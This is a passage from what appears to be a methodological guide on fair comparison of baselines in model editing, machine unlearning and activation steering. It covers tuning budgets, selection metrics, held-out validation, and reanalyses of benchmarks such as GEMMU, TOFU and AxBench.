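7. **Run a second method and a second dataset.** If MEMIT works through the same code and AlphaEdit does not, the shared parts are probably sound. For steering, include a dataset that works well in other models, since failure there says more about the model.

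A method that passes the first five tests and still fails after a proper search probably does not suit the model, and its low score is a fair result. DoLa on Llama 3 nearly meets this standard, because the researchers corrected the scoring, tried many settings and found a reason for the failure inside the model. AlphaEdit on Gemma-2 falls short because nobody has yet tried a version that accounts for the extra normalisation.

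If a port fails one of the early tests and the researchers can't repair it, they should not report its score as an ordinary baseline. They can leave its cell in the results table empty and state which test failed, or compare the methods on a model that the older code supports.

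## Tuning every method fairly

A baseline can be ported, coded and scored correctly and still score too low because nobody tuned it. Researchers try many settings for their own method while developing it, but often only one for each baseline. This uneven tuning can produce a reported gain even when the two methods are equally good.

### How extra trials create a gain

Suppose two teams run the same method under different names. Each setting gives a score between 40 and 80, with all scores in that range equally likely. One team tries a single setting and gets 60 on average. The other tries n settings and reports the best score.

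The best of n scores is below x only if all n scores are below x. If F(x) is the probability that one trial scores below x, the probability for the best of n independent trials is F(x)ⁿ. For scores between a and b, the expected best is therefore

E[best of n] = b − ∫ₐᵇ F(x)ⁿ dx

In this example F(x) = (x − 40)/40, and the formula reduces to 80 − 40/(n + 1).

| Settings tried | 1 | 2 | 5 | 20 | 50 |
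|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected best score | 60.0 | 66.7 | 73.3 | 78.1 | 79.2 |

If two teams use identical methods, but one tries 20 settings and the other tries one, the first will report a gain of about 18 points over the second. If the second team tries five settings, the gap falls to less than 5 points, so even a small search for the baselines removes most of the inflation.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, turned this calculation into a way of reporting results. They estimate F from the trials researchers have already run and plot the expected best score against the number of trials, so readers can compare two methods at equal budgets. They found several published comparisons in which a larger or smaller budget would have changed the conclusion.

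In real tuning, unlike in the example, a published default isn't a random draw. It is probably close to the best setting for the model and data its inventors chose it for, so further trials there add little. But on a new model it may be no better than a guess.

### Three rules of fairness

Researchers who want to treat all methods alike usually use each method's official settings, use the same settings for all of them, or run an equal search over settings for each.

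Using a method's official settings requires no further tuning and leaves little room for manipulation. These settings work best when the model, data and scoring match the original paper, because the inventors have already tuned the method for those conditions. They can fail badly under other conditions, as the default settings for function vectors did on many other models.

Using the same settings for all methods makes sense when an experiment changes one component and keeps the rest fixed, as in the comparison of depth-first and breadth-first training. It is also right for anything that defines the task, such as the facts to insert or the data to forget. It fails when the same value has different effects in different methods. Gradient difference and NPO (negative preference optimisation) both lower the probability of the forget answers, but NPO pushes less hard as the model forgets them.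 On TOFU, Wang and colleagues settled on a retain weight λ of 2 for gradient difference and 20 for NPO, so no single value would have been fair to both.

Giving every method the same number of tuning trials is the best rule for a new model or dataset, where nobody knows the right settings yet. But this doesn't always give each method an equal chance, because a method with five settings is harder to tune than a method with one, and a search can't find a good value outside its range. For steering, the range of strengths matters as much as the number tried.

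### One learning rate, opposite winners

The clearest demonstration of what shared settings can do comes from multimodal unlearning, where the model takes images as well as text. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduced GEMMU, a test set of 139 real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. The model must forget some and keep the others. Each has five training images and ten different test images, and the test questions are also reworded.

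The first comparison used KL Min and RMU on LLaVA-1.5-7B with identical settings. KL Min raises the loss on the forget set and penalises any change in the model's predictions on the retain set. RMU pushes one layer's activations for forget data towards a random vector and keeps its activations for retain data unchanged. The score was average performance on retained concepts minus average performance on forgotten ones, measured on test images and questions.

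At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, RMU clearly outperformed KL Min, which seemed to do nothing. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, KL Min won by a wide margin. Each experiment treated the two methods identically, so researchers who preferred either method could have run only the experiment in which it won and reported in good faith that it was better.

Chew and colleagues then searched the settings separately for nine methods on two models. The table shows the resulting ranks.

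| Method | How it works | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | Raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set | 1 | 2 |
| SCRUB | Moves predictions away from the original model's on the forget set and towards them on the retain set | 4 | 1 |
| IDK | Trains the model to decline questions about the forget set | 2 | 3 |
| RMU | Scrambles activations for the forget set at one layer | 5 | 4 |
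| KL Min | Raises the loss on the forget set and limits changes on the retain set | 3 | 7 |
| MANU | Removes neurons that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set | 6 | 5 |
| LLMU | Raises the loss on the forget set and also trains unrelated answers to its questions | 7 | 6 |
| Gradient ascent | Only raises the loss on the forget set | 8 | 8 |
| NPO | Raises the loss on the forget set, more gently as the model forgets | 9 | 9 |

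Gradient difference, one of the oldest and simplest methods, came first on LLaVA and second on Qwen3-VL. MANU, published in 2025, had beaten it on an earlier benchmark. Tuning may explain only part of that reversal, because GEMMU also uses real knowledge from pre-training instead of invented facts and tests on unseen images. The experiment with two learning rates is better evidence about tuning because it changed only the learning rate.

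Gradient difference didn't solve the task either. It cut LLaVA's accuracy from 72% to 48% on multiple-choice image questions about concepts the model should have kept.

Benchmarks in this field commonly use the same settings for every method. Of eight earlier multimodal benchmarks that Chew and colleagues reviewed, five did this (MMUBench, MLLMU-Bench, CLEAR, UMU-Bench and OFFSIDE). FIUBench and PEBench tuned each method separately, and PULSE did not list its settings. Where a paper didn't explain its choice, Chew and colleagues checked the released code. The count is slightly uncertain because their introduction cites PEBench as using identical settings, while their table lists it as tuned per method.

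### Values at the edge of the range

The GEMMU search was rather narrow. Chew and colleagues tried four learning rates for each of the eight methods that involve training, on each of the two models. In 11 of those 16 searches, the highest rate they tried worked best, which suggests that an even higher one might have done better.

KL Min's learning rates went up to 5 × 10⁻⁵ on LLaVA, where it ranked third, but only up to 2 × 10⁻⁵ on Qwen3-VL, where it ranked seventh. On Qwen3-VL it lowered scores on the concepts it was meant to forget by only about 3%, and on LLaVA it had no effect when the rate was too low. It may have needed a higher rate on Qwen3-VL too, though nobody has tested this.

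The search also kept some important settings fixed, including the retain weight for gradient difference and RMU's layer, which stayed at 7. For methods with an extra setting, it varied one setting at a time, which can miss good combinations. The exact ranks are therefore provisional, and a better search could move several methods up, including gradient difference.

A search over four values can also nearly miss the range where a method works. On the fruit questions in Qwen3-VL, IDK worked only at the highest of its four learning rates, 2 × 10⁻⁴, and left the model's knowledge intact at the other three. If the search had stopped at 10⁻⁴, IDK would have looked useless on these questions.

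### Reading a methods appendix as a reviewer

Most readers can't rerun a comparison, but they can look up the settings. A 2024 paper on unlearning gives enough detail to show how far this gets them. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, propose ULD (Unlearning from Logit Difference). Instead of training the original model to forget, they train a small assistant model to remember the forget set and to have no preference between answers to anything else. They then subtract the assistant's logits, the raw scores from which a model computes token probabilities:

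unlearned logits = original logits − α × assistant logits

If the assistant scores "physicist" far above other words after "Isaac Newton was a famous", subtracting its scores makes that word less likely. Its scores after "Aristotle was a famous" are flat, so subtracting them doesn't change the answer.

On TOFU, the settings were as follows.

| Setting | Baselines | ULD |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ |
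| Retain weight | 1 | 6.5 |
| Batch size | 32 | 32 |
| Weights trained | The original 7-billion-parameter model | Fewer than 20 million LoRA weights on an eight-layer assistant |

The learning rates differ by a factor of 100, but this does not prove that the comparison was unfair, because the two columns describe different training problems. LoRA starts from new matrices and usually needs a much higher learning rate than full fine-tuning. ULD's retain loss pulls the assistant towards a uniform distribution, while a baseline's retain loss preserves correct answers, so the weights 6.5 and 1 apply to different quantities. Ji and colleagues also took the baselines' batch size and learning rate from earlier papers, which follows the official-settings rule.

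A reviewer should question which settings changed between experiments. For a second experiment, on Harry Potter text with a different model, Ji and colleagues lowered ULD's learning rate to 5 × 10⁻⁴ and α from 0.75 to 0.5. They kept the baselines' learning rate and retain weight the same in both experiments. This suggests that they tuned ULD somewhat for each task but not the baselines. They also state in the main text that ULD differs from the baselines only in its learning rate, and they report the retain weight of 6.5 only in the appendix.

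The baselines' retain weight of 1 is the most doubtful choice. The values that Wang and colleagues recommend for the same benchmark are all higher, including 10 for KL Min. Both papers date from 2024, so Ji and colleagues may not have known about these recommendations. But many of their baselines failed by losing knowledge they should have kept, which a higher retain weight is meant to prevent.

Ji and colleagues ran two useful checks. They gave the baselines the same paraphrased and altered training data as ULD, which made the baselines perform worse. They also trained the baselines with LoRA, which saved time but reduced forgetting. However, if those LoRA runs kept the baselines' learning rate of 10⁻⁵, they used a hundredth of the rate ULD used for its own LoRA weights, so a weak result would be expected.

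A reviewer could settle much of this by asking for the strongest baseline to be rerun with three retain weights and three learning rates, nine runs in all. On the largest forget set, that baseline was NPO combined with ordinary training on the retain set. It had a forget quality of 0.29 and a model utility of 0.53, against 0.48 and 0.62 for ULD. The reruns would show whether ULD's lead depends on the baseline's untuned settings.

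### Deciding what to maximise

Tuning usually means maximising a single metric, and in unlearning the choice of metric can favour one method even when the same metric is used for all of them. Ji and colleagues reported each method at the training epoch with the highest forget quality. This rule has little effect on the utility reported for their own method, ULD, because its utility barely changes during training. The baselines lose utility as they forget, so the rule tends to select an epoch when their utility has already dropped.

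The paper's main comparison, in which ULD loses no utility and the most competitive baseline loses 17% on average, depends partly on this rule of selecting for the highest forget quality. With 5% of the authors to forget, NPO alone had a forget quality of 0.68 and a utility of 0.19, while NPO with a KL penalty had a forget quality of 0.44 and a utility of 0.48. The rule would select NPO alone, although someone who wanted a usable model would choose the version with the penalty.

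The difference between retain and forget scores, which GEMMU uses, is more balanced, but it can also reward extra training. The retain questions in the test cover the same facts as those in training, so a method that trains on the retain answers can score higher on them than the original model. On LLaVA, gradient difference raised accuracy on fill-in-the-blank text questions about retained concepts from 66% to 88%, a gain that comes from the extra training and has little to do with careful forgetting.

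Gradient difference still ranks first when the LLaVA ranking is recalculated without credit for such improvements, with a score of about 49 instead of 61. KL Min moves up to second with 32, and IDK drops from second to fourth, just behind SCRUB, which scores about 20.

Fixing one of the two goals avoids having to weigh them against each other. For example, one can require every method to keep 95% of the original model's performance on the retain set, then choose the setting that removes the most. Wang and colleagues instead equalise retention by blending each unlearned model with the original. They argue that tuning alone does this poorly, because small changes in a setting can change the results sharply.

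### Keeping the test data out of the search

Searching for settings on the test data also produces gains from luck. If a method answers half the questions correctly whatever its settings, and the test has 50 questions, the standard error of its score is about 7 points. The best of 20 settings would then score about 63% if their errors were independent, 13 points above the true value. In practice all 20 settings are tested on the same questions, so their errors are partly shared and the effect is smaller, but it still favours whichever method got more trials.

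The remedy is to choose settings on one part of the data and report scores on another. This is easy in editing, where researchers can set aside a few hundred facts for tuning. In unlearning, the forget set is fixed, but researchers can tune on some images or rewordings of each question and test on others.

Chew and colleagues chose settings using the training images, because five images per concept were too few to divide further. This kept the test data out of the search, but their unlearned models often forgot the training images much better than new images of the same thing. Selecting on training images may therefore favour settings that overfit, and could harm some methods more than others. The researchers recommend a separate validation set wherever there is enough data.

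Training loss cannot replace such a set. In *UnlearningSoup*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked unlearning runs on TOFU and found that training loss kept moving in the same direction while test performance first improved and then deteriorated. An experimenter who trains until the loss stops changing would continue past the best model.

### A two-stage search

Scoring every tuning trial properly can cost more than a research group can afford. In *Learning What to Forget*, Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) reworded each test question several times and had a language model judge the answers. One final evaluation pass cost about $180. If a pass covers one model, judging 55 trials of a single method would cost nearly $10,000.

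The search used a score that takes less compute, based on *extraction strength*, which is the share of an answer that a model can complete word for word when given the rest. If a model needs the first 4 tokens of a 10-token answer to produce the other 6, the extraction strength is 0.6. The search maximised the average extraction strength on the retain set minus the average on the forget set.

On TOFU, the search had two stages:

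1. Each method got 50 trials on a model with 1 billion parameters. The first trial used the settings its inventors recommended. Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to decide what to try next, chose the others.
2. The researchers moved the best settings to a model with 8 billion parameters and tried five learning rates there, keeping everything else fixed.

The expensive judge evaluated only the selected models. The final score, *unlearning quality*, is the percentage of forget-set performance removed minus the percentage of retain-set performance lost.

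RMU benefited most visibly from the search. An earlier comparison by Qizhou Wang and others had ranked it below several NPO-type methods on TOFU. After the search, it scored 85.9 on the larger model, while the best NPO-type method scored 62.8. Yüce and colleagues attribute RMU's earlier weakness to its unusual settings, especially the choice of layer. Their own method, ATWU, which concentrates the forgetting on the tokens that carry the information, scored 91.7, about 29 points above the best NPO-type method but only about 6 above the well-tuned RMU.

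RMU could still be better than this, because the search selected values at or near the limits of its ranges. The first stage covered learning rates up to 5 × 10⁻⁵ and selected 4.9 × 10⁻⁵. The second stage allowed up to five times that value and selected 2.2 × 10⁻⁴. The selected layer, 4, was the lowest in the range. Any one of these results would be a good reason to extend the search.

Old methods don't always perform well even after a careful search. Gradient difference, which did best in GEMMU on LLaVA, scored only 22.4 here. The selected settings also confirm that methods need very different balances between forgetting and retaining. The retain term had about 34 times the weight of the forget term in NPO, but one twenty-fifth of the forget term's weight in DPO, which trains the model to prefer a refusal to the original answer.

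### When the cheap score misleads

A substitute score is useful only if it ranks settings roughly as the real evaluation would. In tests on the smaller model, FUNDIAL had almost the same extraction-strength score as ATWU (0.712 against 0.717), but the judge gave it an unlearning quality of only 35.4, against 78.1 for ATWU. FUNDIAL had suppressed the original wording of the answers, but the model still gave the information when asked in other words.

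The search can also select a setting that ruins something the substitute does not measure. JensUn, another baseline, reached an unlearning quality of 88.3 on the larger model, ahead of RMU. But on ordinary requests, a judge preferred its answers to the original model's only 11% of the time, and its text had become highly repetitive. Yüce and colleagues therefore don't count it as the runner-up. Nothing in the search penalised repetitive text, so a different setting might have unlearned nearly as much and kept the model usable. Reading a few sample answers from each of the top five trials would help catch such problems with little effort.

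Counting trials also leaves out the work that went into developing a method. Yüce and colleagues ran some of their additional experiments on an earlier version of the code, where ATWU's scores differed by roughly 10 points. ATWU's selected settings on TOFU are all round numbers (0.5, 3, 7 and 0.05, for example), unlike those of the other methods, so someone may have chosen them by hand. Such development work is normal for a new method, and no protocol can ensure that an old baseline gets the same attention. But "50 trials each" therefore slightly understates the new method's budget.

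### What a search costs

Yang and colleagues report run times in *UnlearningSoup* that can help in planning such a search. On a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, one run on TOFU took 10.5 minutes with gradient difference and 20.5 minutes with NPO. A full evaluation took 2.7 minutes, and a check of extraction strength alone took 3 seconds. Training therefore takes more time than evaluation, though a paid judge could make evaluation the larger expense.

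On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, a search with seven runs took 4.8 GPU-hours for gradient difference and 8.4 for NPO. Gradient difference could have had about twelve runs in the time NPO took for seven. A paper should therefore state whether it gives each method the same number of trials or the same computing time. All seven methods in the study took about 40 GPU-hours together, which is feasible for most groups that can run these models.

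They also propose an alternative to the seven-run search that needs about 70% less training. It involves training two models, which may differ only in random seed, and then searching for the best blend of their weights with the original model's. Each blend takes seconds to check because it requires no training. The best blend usually beat the best model from the seven-run search.

The weakest method gained the most from this. On a combined score for forgetting and retaining, gradient difference rose from 6.23 to 7.19 on the 8-billion-parameter model, while the strongest method, BS-T, rose from 8.06 to 8.23. Better selection for both methods therefore cut BS-T's lead by over 40%. Gradient difference still produced much worse text, with a judged quality of 2.1 against 7.8 for BS-T. Blending changes the final model as well as helping to find settings, so a paper that uses it for its own method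 should also use it for the baselines.

Groups that use a shared library such as OpenUnlearning can reuse its training code for these searches, but its default settings still need tuning. When only a few extra runs are possible, they are best used on the strongest baseline, starting with any setting whose selected value lies at the edge of the range searched.

### Matching the number of edits per update

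In model editing, the number of facts inserted per update can matter more than any learning rate. Suresh and Hariharan's rerun of AlphaEdit inserted 2,000 facts in batches of 100, so it changed the weights 20 times, whereas inserting the facts one by one would have changed them 2,000 times.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, explain why the number of updates matters so much for locate-then-edit methods. As edits make the matrix W larger, the search for the next target vector v tends to find a longer vector, and writing it into W makes W larger still. Under their assumptions, the squared size of W grows roughly exponentially with the number of updates.

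Suppose each update adds 0.1% to the squared size. After 20 updates it has grown by 2%, which hardly matters. After 2,000 it is more than seven times as large, and after 20,000 it is hundreds of millions of times as large. An editor can therefore look stable when tested with large batches and still collapse when facts arrive one at a time.

Liu and colleagues' remedy, NAS (Norm-Anchor Scaling), rescales every v to a length measured on the unedited model. They tested all editors on the full CounterFact stream of 20,877 edits, with one fact per update. On Llama-3-8B, efficacy was 98.0 with NAS, 66.3 with AlphaEdit and 51.0 with MEMIT, which is about chance. In the rerun, which used batches of 100, AlphaEdit scored 99.3 on the same model, though after only a tenth as many facts. Readers would learn little about either editor from a table that took AlphaEdit's score from one procedure and a rival's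 from the other.

Matching the procedure gives every editor the same task, but it doesn't tune the editors for that task. MEMIT is designed to insert many facts at once, so one fact per update is close to its worst case. Testing it this way is fair if each correction must take effect immediately. Otherwise, each editor should be allowed to use the batch size that suits it, within the same limit on delay.

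The same study adds to the evidence that AlphaEdit had unsuitable settings in the LocFT-BF comparison, where it failed almost completely on zsRE with Qwen2.5-7B. On the same model and dataset, Liu and colleagues measured an efficacy of 97.3 for AlphaEdit after 19,086 single edits, slightly above NAS's 96.8.

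## Choosing the simple baselines that steering must beat

Careful tuning helps only the baselines that a paper includes. Steering has many alternatives, because people can change a model's behaviour just by changing the prompt.

### Four competitors and the claims they test

*Prompting* means writing the desired behaviour into the model's instructions. Comparing steering with prompting tests the claim that steering is a useful way to control a model. Anyone can try prompting in a minute, so a steering method that scores lower needs some other advantage to be useful. *On representation steering* (2025) advises researchers to start every comparison with prompting.

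A *fine-tuning* baseline tests whether steering makes good use of training data. Many steering methods learn from labelled examples, and the same examples could train a LoRA adapter instead. If LoRA scores higher, a paper arguing for steering should measure some other advantage, such as speed or size. *On representation steering* warns against vague claims of efficiency.

In the *difference in means* baseline, the steering vector w is the average activation on text with the concept minus the average on text without it, as in Panickssery and colleagues' work on Llama 2. Comparing a more elaborate method with this baseline tests whether the method finds a better direction.

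Suppose each activation has two numbers. Two texts about baseball give (3, 1) and (5, 1), and two other texts give (1, 1) and (1, 3). The averages are (4, 1) and (1, 2), so their difference is w = (3, −1). The 3 may well reflect baseball, but the −1 comes from a single text, the one that gave (1, 3), and could be an accident. With more examples, such accidents tend to average out. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that vectors built from 5 to 30 examples varied widely with the sample, while those built from 200 to 500 were almost identical. A difference-in-means baseline built from a dozen examples is therefore probably weaker than it needs to be.

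A *random direction* tests whether the choice of direction matters. A large enough push in any direction changes what a model writes, and a judge may find traces of the target concept in the result. The random vector should have the same length as the real one and be tried at the same strengths. A single random vector isn't enough, since it could be unusually good or bad.

### How AxBench scores steering

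AxBench, which Wu and colleagues released in January 2025, compares most of these competing methods in one test. It covers two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts for each of the four layers. A concept can be as simple as "terms related to apple trees". Methods that need training get 144 short examples per concept, half of which contain the concept. The steered model then gets ordinary instructions unrelated to the concept, and should follow them while working the concept into its answers.

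A judge model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (c), for following the instruction (i) and for fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

and is 0 if any of the three is 0. In a later experiment with the same scoring, researchers amplified an "alcohol" feature and asked the model how to say "good evening" in French. It answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking. The judge gave 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, so the score was 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. With a "China" feature amplified, the model responded to a question about Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. That earned 2 for the concept and 1 for fluency but 0 for the instruction, so the score was 0. An ordinary average would have given it 1.

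For each steering method, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on half of the instructions and scored the best one on the other half. The table shows the average scores. Each model's column is an average over two layers, and the 2B figure for LoRA is calculated from its other scores.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | All four settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 |
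| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 |

LoReFT is a form of fine-tuning that trains small changes to the activations instead of the weights. ReFT-r1 learns a single direction that both detects the concept and steers towards it. ReFT-r1 is Wu and colleagues' own method, so they had an interest in how the other steering methods scored, though they also reported that it lost to prompting and to both forms of fine-tuning. Prompting beat LoReFT only in the larger model, and the two did equally well in the 2B model.

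### Why sparse autoencoders came last

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation x as a list of features, of which only a few are active at a time. An encoder turns x into feature activations a, and a decoder turns a back into an approximation of x. Each feature has its own vector d in the decoder. To steer, one sets the activation of one feature to a chosen value α. If the code also adds back the part of x that the SAE failed to reconstruct, everything else cancels and the new activation is

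x + (α − a)d

where a is now that one feature's original activation. SAE steering therefore pushes along a fixed direction, just as difference in means does. The SAE found the direction without labelled examples, though, so someone has to work out what each feature stands for.

AxBench took both its concepts and its SAE features from Neuronpedia, a website where a language model has labelled features by describing the text on which they are active. If a label is wrong, SAEs are at a disadvantage even though every concept came from one of their features, because the SAE gets the wrong feature for the concept while LoRA and ReFT-r1 learn the concept from examples. Wu and colleagues partly blamed poor labels for the SAEs' low score.

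Feature labels can't fully explain the SAE baseline's low scores. AxBench included a variant, SAE-A, that ignored these labels and instead used the feature that best detected the concept in labelled examples. It scored 0.186 and 0.143 on the two layers of the 9B model, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 for the ordinary SAE baseline.

Even before AxBench, *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task* criticized an earlier evaluation for not trying to get the best performance out of SAEs.

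### Selecting features by what they do

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) proposed in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that good detectors can be bad at steering because some features mainly respond to the input, while others mainly affect the output. When they strongly amplified a feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B that is active on words like "primary", the model wrote "school" over and over, as if it had just read "primary". A feature for "hair" in layer 22 instead produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

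They compute an *output score* to tell the two kinds of feature apart. They convert the feature's decoder vector directly into the 20 tokens it should promote, amplify the feature while the model continues the phrase "In my experience,", and check how probable the highest-ranked of those tokens becomes. This takes about six seconds per feature. Features with high output scores are mostly in later layers, but even within those layers, discarding low-scoring features improved steering, while discarding the same number at random did not.

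They then applied the filter to AxBench's concepts on the 9B model.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as published in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, Arad and colleagues' rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, with the strictest filter | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as published in AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting, as published in AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but the filter produced only part of it. Three quarters of the rise at layer 31, and a little over a quarter at layer 20, came before any filtering. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain this earlier rise. They also used a different judge model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and averaged in a different order.

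The order of averaging affects the score. AxBench computes the harmonic mean for each answer and then averages the results. Arad and colleagues first averaged each of the three ratings over five answers and then took the harmonic mean. Suppose one answer gets (2, 0, 2) for concept, instruction and fluency, and another gets (0, 2, 2). Under AxBench's rule both answers score 0, so the average is 0. Averaging first gives (1, 1, 2), which has a harmonic mean of 1.2. Averaging first can never give a lower score than AxBench's rule, and it raises the score most when answers fail in different ways.

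The comparison with the rivals is therefore weak, because Arad and colleagues copied those scores from AxBench. The filter makes it weaker still. In AxBench each concept belongs to one feature, so discarding a feature also removes its concept. The filtered SAE score covers only the concepts that survived, while ReFT-r1's covers all 500. A fair version would rerun ReFT-r1 on the surviving concepts with the same judge and the same averaging. (The paper also credits the filtered SAE with 90.7% of the best steering method's score at layer 20. That is its ratio to LoRA's 0.602; compared with ReFT-r1 it is 86.7%.)

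In their own rerun, filtering raised the scores from 0.293 to 0.546 and from 0.387 to 0.470, and these gains don't depend on any copied score. They are good evidence that AxBench's way of choosing features understated how well SAEs can steer, though some of the improvement may come from the concepts left after filtering being easier.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the features with the highest statistical scores is suboptimal across several steering methods and tasks. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), the share of features that did not respond at any tested strength ranged from 2.7% at layer 20 of a 9B model to 46% at layer 36. A range of strengths that suits one layer can therefore make nearly half the features in a deeper layer look useless.

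### The trained vector that AxBench underrated

AxBench's plain steering vector, trained on the labelled examples, was another weak baseline, though it got less attention than SAEs. It scored between 0.001 and 0.072 depending on the setting, so ReFT-r1, at 0.543, looked like a huge advance.

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which shares four of AxBench's eight authors, retested this vector a few months later. It gave each combination of method and training objective the same 72-run search on the Gemma-2 models. It also varied the steering strength at random during training, which made training more stable. With the ordinary language-modelling objective, the plain vector now scored 0.663 and 0.568 on the 2B model and 0.788 and 0.580 on the 9B model, averaging 0.650.

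In every comparison of averages from AxBench, ReFT-r1 beat the trained vector by at least 0.47 points. The retrained vector beats ReFT-r1 by about 0.11. Nobody has retrained ReFT-r1 in the same way, so it might regain the lead, but the original gap was mostly due to the vector's poor training.

The later work introduced a new objective called RePS, which trains the vector to make the model favor answers with the concept over answers without it. RePS raised the plain vector's average to 0.720. On the 2B model, some RePS-trained methods beat prompting; LoRA, for example, scored 0.798 and 0.793, against 0.698 and 0.731 for prompting. Prompting stayed ahead on the 9B model, and on the newer Gemma-3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters it beat the best RePS method by 0.26 and 0.28.

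HyperSteer, which trains a network to produce steering vectors, is now the one steering method above prompting on the AxBench leaderboard that Wu and colleagues maintain. It averages 0.917 and prompting averages 0.894, but HyperSteer's average covers only two of the four settings. Prompting averages 0.903 on those two, and the difference of 0.014 is too small to show which method is better. The filtered SAE's leaderboard average of 0.508 also can't be compared directly with the four-setting averages, because it covers only the 9B model.

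### The 2026 reply in defence of SAEs

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen argued in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench had not tested SAEs fairly. They kept AxBench's scoring but replaced its method for finding and labelling features.

Jørgensen and Hansen took their labels from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For every SAE feature, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active, and predicted that the post had a given tag when this share passed a threshold. They scored these predictions against the real tags with a version of the F1 score that corrects for how rare a tag is. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with a low output score, then kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.

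They steered Gemma-2-9B at layers 17 and 32 and chose the strength for each pair separately from 20 values. On several of the eleven forums, the overall score came close to the roughly 0.6 that AxBench reports for LoRA but stayed below prompting. On the concept rating alone, the gap to prompting mostly closed.

Some of their controls make this more convincing. They kept layer 17 and four of the forums out of the tuning. They also steered with 100 random features and the original Neuronpedia labels, and got results largely consistent with AxBench, so their setup doesn't simply give everything a higher score. When they used the original labels with the features their procedure had chosen, steering still worked better than with random features, which better labels alone can't explain. Removing the output score or using less sparse SAEs made only a modest difference.

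The comparison with LoRA is the weakest part of the case. Jørgensen and Hansen compared SAEs on Stack Exchange tags with LoRA on AxBench's concepts, without running LoRA on the tags. The tags seem to be easier. Prompting also scored clearly higher when they reran it there, and they suggest that the model understands the simpler labels better. If LoRA's score rose too, SAEs would fall behind it again.

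AxBench starts from a concept and measures how well each method can steer towards it, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen searched many tags and features for the best matches and tested those. This may explain why choosing features by detection worked for them and not for SAE-A, which needed a feature for every concept on AxBench's list, even when the SAE had no good one. Their higher score is little help to someone who wants to steer towards a topic outside the best 50.

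The difference in layers probably matters less, since layer 32 is next to AxBench's layer 31, but the model may matter more, because Jørgensen and Hansen did not manage to steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the SAEs available for it.

### Did AxBench use one strength for every feature?

Jørgensen and Hansen say the two studies chose steering strength differently. According to them, AxBench used one strength for all features. If so, this seriously handicapped the SAE baseline, because features differ greatly in how much strength they need.

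The claim about a single strength looks like a misreading, because the other descriptions contradict it. Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength for each concept, which is the same as choosing it for each SAE feature, since each concept has one feature. Arad and colleagues, who set out to repeat the AxBench procedure, used five instructions per concept to choose the strength and five to test it. The RePS experiments split each concept's ten instructions in the same way, which Wu and colleagues call the original setting. The surest check is to count the distinct strengths in AxBench's saved results.

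A smaller difference is how the studies chose steering strengths. Jørgensen and Hansen chose each strength using 15 answers and tested it on the other 5, rotating the split and repeating the procedure ten times. AxBench chose each strength using only 5 answers. With so few, a mediocre strength can score best by luck and then do worse on the held-out answers. Prompting avoids this problem because it has no strength to choose. But random features scored about the same in the 2026 study as in AxBench, which suggests that better-chosen strengths contributed little to the improvement.

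The judge may explain some of the remaining difference between prompting and steering. Jørgensen and Hansen found answers that deserved credit but got none. In one, a model with a "cavalry" feature amplified explained that a horse was ready to eat, and the judge gave it 0 for the concept. A prompt contains the concept's label, so a prompted model will usually name the concept, while a steered model may refer to it only indirectly. A strict judge could therefore favour prompting, but a small trial with Danish students found no clear bias of this kind.

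### Is prompting a fair competitor?

Jørgensen and Hansen write that prompting "can seem unfair" as a baseline, because developers train these models specifically to follow instructions. The models have not been trained to respond sensibly to a vector added at layer 20.

This objection matters little for practical control. An operator who wants a model to mention baseball doesn't care why prompting works, and the training that makes it work has already been done. If anything, AxBench's setup favored steering, because steering could be tuned over 14 strengths while prompting used one automatically written prompt per concept. Jørgensen and Hansen largely accept this. They call feature steering a form of "controlled damage" and consider it useful mainly for research.

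Readers can easily miss the damage steering does if a paper reports only how strongly the behaviour appears. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared difference-in-means steering with prompting on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. On personality traits, steering scored 90.8 out of 100 and prompting 87.9. On imitating public figures such as Marie Curie, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. Across all trials, steering lowered the relevance of the answers to 44.0, compared with about 80 for prompting, and their coherence from about 88 to 49.3. Bas and Novak used a single layer without a search, and the averages may include steering strengths that were plainly too high, so a better-tuned vector would probably do less harm. Even so, the near tie on personality traits doesn't mean the two methods were equally usable.

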